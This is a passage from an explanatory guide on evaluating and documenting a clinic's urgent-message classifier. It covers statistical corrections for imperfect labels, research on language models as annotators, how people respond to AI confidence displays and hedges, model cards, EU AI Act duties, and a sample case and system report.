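Staff should label the sample without seeing the system's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 labels, people who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them. The suggestions did not speed up their work, but they changed the mix of labels and made the model appear more accurate when the researchers scored it against those labels.

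### Reading some messages more often than others

The sample doesn't have to give every message the same chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe design-based supervised learning, which requires only that each item's chance is known and above zero. For message $i$, let $g_i$ be the predicted label, $y_i$ the hand label and $\pi_i$ the chance that staff read it. The corrected label is

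$$\tilde y_i=g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-g_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if staff read the message and 0 if they didn't. In the full method, a second model makes the predictions, using the classifier's label and other information about the message. The clinic's own labels are enough to show the idea.

Staff read 500 of the 925 flagged messages and 500 of the 9,075 others. Each flagged message they read therefore stands for 1.85 messages, and each of the others for 18.15. They find 257 false alarms in the first set and 3 urgent messages in the second, so the corrected total is

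$$925-257\times1.85+3\times18.15=504,$$

or about 5.0%. The interval is roughly 4.4% to 5.7%, narrower than before with the same number of hand labels, because staff read more of the messages whose labels were most in doubt. (With only three misses in the sample, the interval is approximate.) If staff had read only flagged messages, the others would have had a zero chance of selection, and nothing in the data would have shown how many urgent ones the system missed.

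The corrected labels average out to the true share, both overall and within each branch, so staff can compare the two branches' averages without creating a false difference. A single corrected label can still look absurd, such as the $1-1.85=-0.85$ given to a false alarm that staff read.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals computed from them without correction contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction method on 18 real datasets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. The proportion estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval contained the true value in under 1% of trials. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand labels raised that to 96%.

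The typical error of the corrected estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 hand labels alone. Getting the same improvement from hand labeling would take about 35 more labels. For a dataset on toxic language, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so using the model barely improved the estimate.

### Language models as research annotators

Social scientists now use language models to label speeches, posts and survey answers, then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

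They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran the same analysis on the human labels and on the model's, and checked whether both found a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. These are some of the results:

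| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The paper's headline figures are overall risks, with wrong conclusions in 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The larger models in the table missed and reversed fewer real differences than the smallest one, but found false differences just as often.

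Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, yet half of the conclusions were wrong. Strong agreement among human labellers didn't predict a lower risk of wrong conclusions either. Errors were most common when a result was close to the 5% threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

A dishonest researcher could do much more damage by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This is partly because 18 models and five prompts allow 90 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99%.

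Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways to reduce the risk. On average, using 1,000 human labels and ignoring the language model worked best, lowering the overall risk to about 20%. Adding human labels to the model's labels without a correction still produced false differences in at least 30% of cases. One correction lowered that rate to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, but corrections also increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points.

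### Replies and a later test

In a reply called *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change a study's result, and notes that a separate team led by Eddie Yang found the same. But he doubts the error rates, because Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, and a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the human labelers. About half of the hypotheses also came from splitting texts by features such as whether they contained a certain word. Few researchers would choose to study these features, and the features themselves may influence the model's labels.

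Card was also surprised that the corrections did no better than hand labels alone, since Egami and colleagues' theory suggests that they should. He wonders whether a few cases distorted the average. The clinic's example suggests another partial explanation. Relying too much on a weak classifier is slightly worse than ignoring it, and hand labels are also needed to learn how much to rely on it. Yang's team found that design-based supervised learning usually needed 800 to 1,000 hand labels before it helped.

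These objections make the 31% a weaker estimate of how often published studies are wrong, and the models tested are now old. The objections don't affect the finding that different models and prompts lead to different conclusions, because that finding doesn't depend on which labels are right.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) avoided the doubt about human labels by using two tasks with known answers. One asked models to find AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, which predate public chatbots. The other asked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, with pairs chosen so that neither day was lower on average.

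They propose that researchers publish the full procedure in advance, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody could have tuned the prompt to that model. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, about 73% of the false results disappeared on the next model. In a test the team registered in advance, six of seven disappeared.

The diary result may partly reflect chance. The team counted a result as false if a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which random guessing would do 31% of the time. Such a chance result would often disappear with the next model. The peer reviews are better evidence because every "AI" label there is an error.

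Waiting for a new model also will not correct errors that old and new models share. If both mistake formal English for machine writing, the new model will produce the same false result, and the researcher will need a random sample of hand-labelled reviews to discover the error.

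## Telling the user what the system cannot know

The clinic's staff may have measured all of these faults, but a nurse who opens the inbox sees only a label or a number beside each message. She has to decide how far to rely on it for that patient. The manager has to decide whether to use the system at all, and for which messages, and needs to know where the labels came from and which patients the tests covered. The clinic should therefore write a report on each case for the nurse and a separate report on the system for the manager.

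### What a number about one message can't show

The case report may give a probability, a phrase such as "probably urgent", a list of possible categories or a refusal. If it gives a refusal, it should also give the reason, because the nurse's next step depends on it. If the message is too vague, she can ask the patient a question. If staff never tested the system on that kind of patient, she should ignore the software and judge the message herself.

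The system report covers the source of the labels, the populations tested, the dates of the data, accuracy and calibration by group, and known failures. None of this can go into the probability, because the software calculates the probability as if its labels, sample and assumptions were sound. Three examples from earlier sections show what the nurse would miss:

| Limit | What the nurse sees | What is true |
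|---|---|---|
| The label is a proxy (same-day appointments) | 80% for an office worker's message, 50% for a shift worker's | The two messages are equally urgent |
| Nobody tested children separately | 90% confidence in an answer about a child | Such answers are right 70% of the time |
| The model assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with age | 67% for patients of every age | 100% for the young and the old, 0% for the middle-aged |

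When the software can detect that a limit applies to a message, such as one about a child, it should print a warning next to that message. Staff training has to cover limits the software can't detect, such as the use of a proxy label.

### How people respond to a confidence figure

People tend to overestimate how reliable a language model's answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely answers from three models were to be right. These estimates were less well calibrated than the models' own confidence and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

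The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people generally remained less well calibrated than the models. Matching the wording helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is informative. If a model wrongly assigns high confidence to orange urine being an emergency, its explanation will still sound confident.

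A confidence label has only a small effect on whether people believe an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots included a label showing high confidence (such as "85%") or low confidence ("30%"), regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated the answers 3.77 on average with a high-confidence label and 3.62 with a low-confidence one, so they leaned towards believing the answer even when the label showed low confidence.

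Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But trust fell further, on average, among those who had seen high confidence. The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, so it can't show what people would do with such labels or how they would interpret them after a month.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recalibrating a model's predictions changes people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people made loan decisions. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's choices followed the predictions about as closely with recalibration as without it. Twenty cases are probably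 too few for anyone to notice an average calibration gap of nine percentage points or less.

A further adjustment did change their choices. It comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people treat risk, in which people respond to a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Under prospect theory's probability weighting function with $\gamma=0.71$, a value estimated for Americans, people treat 90% as about 79% and 5% as about 11%. Nizri and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the displayed number so that people would treat it as the calibrated probability. People's choices then followed the displayed predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone. Their trust ratings didn't differ, so a clinic that only asks nurses whether they trust a display could miss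 a change in what they do.

The clinic shouldn't copy this adjustment, though. A true chance of 5% would appear on the screen as about 1.6%, and a nurse who applied the agreed 5% threshold to the displayed numbers would pass over messages with a true chance of almost 11%. People may also follow the adjusted predictions more closely simply because most of the numbers are more extreme, which doesn't mean they make better decisions.

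People can also learn to correct for misleading confidence scores themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each made 50 judgements about whether an AI's answer was right. In practice they could use only the AI's stated confidence, and after each judgement they found out whether the AI had been right.

| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
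|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence on wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in the reversed condition were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for the accuracy $v$ that a person infers from a stated confidence $c$:

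$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

This is essentially Platt scaling, with the person adjusting $b$ and $w$ after each trial. The average starting values were about $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$. Someone with those values would read a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 10% as 29%.

The conditions were unusually favourable because confidence was so informative that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time, and feedback was immediate. A nurse who phones flagged patients learns which flags were false alarms, but she seldom learns what happened to patients whose messages the system did not flag. The clinic could let new staff practise on 50 old messages with known outcomes, including some the system missed.

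### Why hedging can lower reliance on right answers too

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but this may be urgent" usually makes people rely less on the answer it accompanies, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a nurse acts on a share $A$ of unhedged answers and $A-\delta$ of hedged ones. If the system hedges a share $h_R$ of its right answers and $h_W$ of its wrong ones, the difference between how often she acts on right and on wrong answers is

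$$(A-\delta h_R)-(A-\delta h_W)=\delta\,(h_W-h_R).$$

A disclaimer on every message lowers the user's reliance on right and wrong answers equally, so it doesn't help her spot errors. If hedges instead appear on 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and each lowers her reliance by 40 percentage points, her average reliance falls 24 points more on wrong answers than on right ones.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it. They showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked what they would do after the AI's move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. The last column below uses that rate to estimate how many right moves people would accept plus how many wrong moves they would not accept, out of 100 moves.

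| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| The same, with hedges only on moves known to be wrong | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

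With the usual message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedging the answers known to be wrong helped further, but no real system can identify which of its answers are wrong.

Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did no better than the description alone. Only 69% of these hedges were on wrong moves. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. When a right move had such a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When a wrong move had no hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. That rise may be chance, but people could also have taken the missing hedge as a sign that the move was right.

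The participants said what they would do but didn't take part in a live puzzle. The AI was also so unreliable that rejecting every move would have scored 64. Still, the result fits the formula. Before the clinic adds hedges to its display, staff should check how often the hedges would appear on correct labels and on wrong ones.

### When a display helps

A confidence score is most useful when the user and the system disagree, but it can be least informative then. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players answered questions in teams, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. When players and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was almost no help in deciding who was right. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other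 correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

Agreement from an AI teammate could also mislead players. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time. Explanations that cited particular clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

The best form of help seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people AI answers that were right 60% of the time. On LSAT logic questions, with 20 people in each group, accuracy was 48.5% for people who saw only the answer and 47.0% for those who also saw probabilities. A written explanation from the language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Even so, people who saw explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

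On visual puzzles, neither probabilities nor explanations improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. A plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question. A nurse can check "flagged because of a fever after a new medicine" against the message in the same way, so the clinic should try showing a reason next to the number.

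A warning also helps only if the person who receives it can do better than the system. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people relied less on low-confidence advice but made no better decisions, because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them. Suppose the system flags 300 messages as doubtful and is right on 70% of them. A nurse who reads the same words and is also right 70% of the time doesn't improve accuracy, but if she phones the patients and is right 95% of the time, she gets 75 more messages right.

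Users also have to understand the display. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom drew up rotas. One version showed the forecast as a single line. Another added a shaded band, wider where the forecast was less certain, and a button that opened an explanation.

Participants found the days that needed action almost perfectly with either version. When asked for the days with the least uncertain forecast, though, they scored only 0.38 out of 1. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be reasonable when forecasts are uncertain, but here many people also misread the band. A plain instruction, such as "plan one extra nurse on Tuesday, because this forecast is unreliable", might work better.

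### Numbers, words and frequencies

People interpret a confidence percentage in different ways. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work, and a reader who believes that will probably check less.

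Words such as "likely" are even more ambiguous. In 1964, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described asking colleagues what odds they meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, a phrase they had agreed to write. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014 that readers in 24 countries took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions.

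People can badly overestimate a small risk when it is described in words. In 2004, Peter Knapp and colleagues told patients on cholesterol-lowering statins about one side effect, constipation. Patients who read that it was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, and those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. A phrase alone would be a poor choice for the clinic, where the threshold is 5%, because "unlikely to be urgent" could describe both a 1% chance, which staff have agreed to pass, and a 10% chance, which they have agreed to flag.

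A frequency, such as "9 of 10 such messages were urgent", makes it clearer what the writer is counting. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which showing uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the system and made them less prone to favour their first opinion. To use this format, the clinic must also define "such messages", which is the reference class problem again. Printing the definition lets a nurse object that this patient is different.

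A frequency such as "nine of ten" should appear with the number of cases behind it, since it might rest on ten messages or on a thousand. Using the same denominator throughout makes frequencies easier to compare. At the clinic, for example, 486 of every 1,000 messages marked "urgent" are urgent, compared with about 6 of every 1,000 marked "not urgent".

A sensible default is to show a number first, with the frequency and the group it comes from underneath, and to use a phrase only if the clinic prints its definition. But the evidence for any one format is thin, and most of it comes from other tasks. The clinic should give several nurses the same past messages in two formats and count their right and wrong decisions.

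### Datasheets and model cards

Developers already have templates for the system report. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018, lists questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) is a template for reporting a trained model's intended use, its test data, and its results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups.

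A short, honest entry can prevent harm. If the hospital software in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had come with the line "Label: total medical cost in the following year", a hospital could have asked whether cost was a good measure of illness before using the software on patients.

Developers often leave out the information that users most need. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined model cards, the documentation published with models, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

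Filling in the section may not help much. For each entry, the writer should be able to name a decision that it could change. "Caught 18 of 20 urgent messages about children" is useful because a manager could use it to decide that nurses should read those messages. "The model may contain biases and should be used with care" is a disclaimer that applies to every answer, so it has the weakness described above.

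### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those for the triage of patients in emergency care. Whether a clinic's inbox software counts would depend on its intended purpose and on whether it is a medical device. Three articles matter most here:

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
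| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Examine them for bias and gaps, and set out assumptions about what they are supposed to measure |
| 13, information | Give the organisation using the system instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
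| 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep to it throughout the system's life, and declare the level and the measures used in the instructions |

Article 10 comes close to requiring a check for proxy labels, because a provider who has to write down what "same-day appointment" is supposed to measure may notice the problem. But the article governs how the provider handles data and doesn't by itself require the provider to tell a nurse about that assumption. None of the three articles mentions calibration, so a provider could declare an accuracy of 94.75% without saying whether cases scored at 5% turn out to be positive about 5% of the time. A clinic that relies on scores should ask for calibration results in its contract.

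Article 13 also requires that the clinic be informed, not the patient. Under Article 26, organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used, but need not give them a confidence figure for each decision.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a clinic that wants this information has to ask for it.

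### A sample report for the clinic

The case below is one of the messages about a tight chest from the first section. It has a 30% chance of being urgent, which falls in the range where referral to a nurse is worthwhile, so the software passes the message to a nurse without a label.

**Case page**

| What the page shows | What the reader decides with it |
|---|---|
| **No label. A nurse should read this message now.** | Whether to open it before the rest of the queue |
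| **Chance that it is urgent: 30%.** Of 1,000 messages like this one, 300 were urgent (plausible range 27% to 33%). | Whether to phone. The clinic's threshold is 5%, so yes |
| **"Like this one" means** the same words about a tight chest, the same age band and the same history. | Whether something else about this patient, such as a recent operation, makes the 30% a poor guide |
| **Reason for the referral:** the recorded details fit both a pulled muscle and an emergency. | What to ask. Reading the message again won't settle it, but asking whether the pain spreads to the arm may help |
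| **Coverage:** an adult, writing in English through the portal. The system's tests included many such messages. | Whether to use the figure at all. For a child, this line would advise ignoring it |
| **Shown to the patient:** "A nurse has not read this yet. If the pain is severe or getting worse, call the emergency number now." | Whether the patient waits for a reply |

**System page**

| What the page shows | What the reader decides with it |
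|---|---|
| **Purpose:** sorting adults' portal messages into urgent and not urgent. Nobody has tested it on typed-up phone calls. | Which messages to run through it |
| **Labels:** trained on same-day appointments, tested against the judgement of nurses who phoned the patients. Shift workers get fewer such appointments than office workers who are equally ill. | Whether to read shift workers' messages that score just under the threshold |
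| **Dates:** training messages from 2025, last test in September 2026. | Which messages to read by hand after a later drug recall |
| **In a week of 10,000 messages:** 925 flagged, of which 450 are urgent. | How many nurses to schedule for the flagged messages |
| **Misses:** 50 of the week's 500 urgent messages, or about 1 in 180 of those marked "not urgent". | How soon somebody should read the "not urgent" pile |
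| **Calibration near the threshold:** of 1,000 test messages scored 4% to 6%, 52 were urgent (plausible range 4.0% to 6.8%). | Whether to keep flagging at 5% |
| **Children:** caught 18 of 20 urgent messages (plausible range 70% to 97%). **Spanish:** 3 of 3 (44% to 100%). | To have nurses read all of these messages until there are more test cases |
| **Known fault:** the model assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with age, and gives the wrong scores for one drug whose side effect spares the middle-aged. | To ignore the score when a message names that drug |
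| **Other sites:** where only 1% of messages are urgent, about 15% of flags would be right. | Whether a new branch can use the system before testing it on its own messages |
| **Next test:** December 2026. Staff report missed urgent messages to the clinic's manager. | When to check this page again, and whom to tell about an error |
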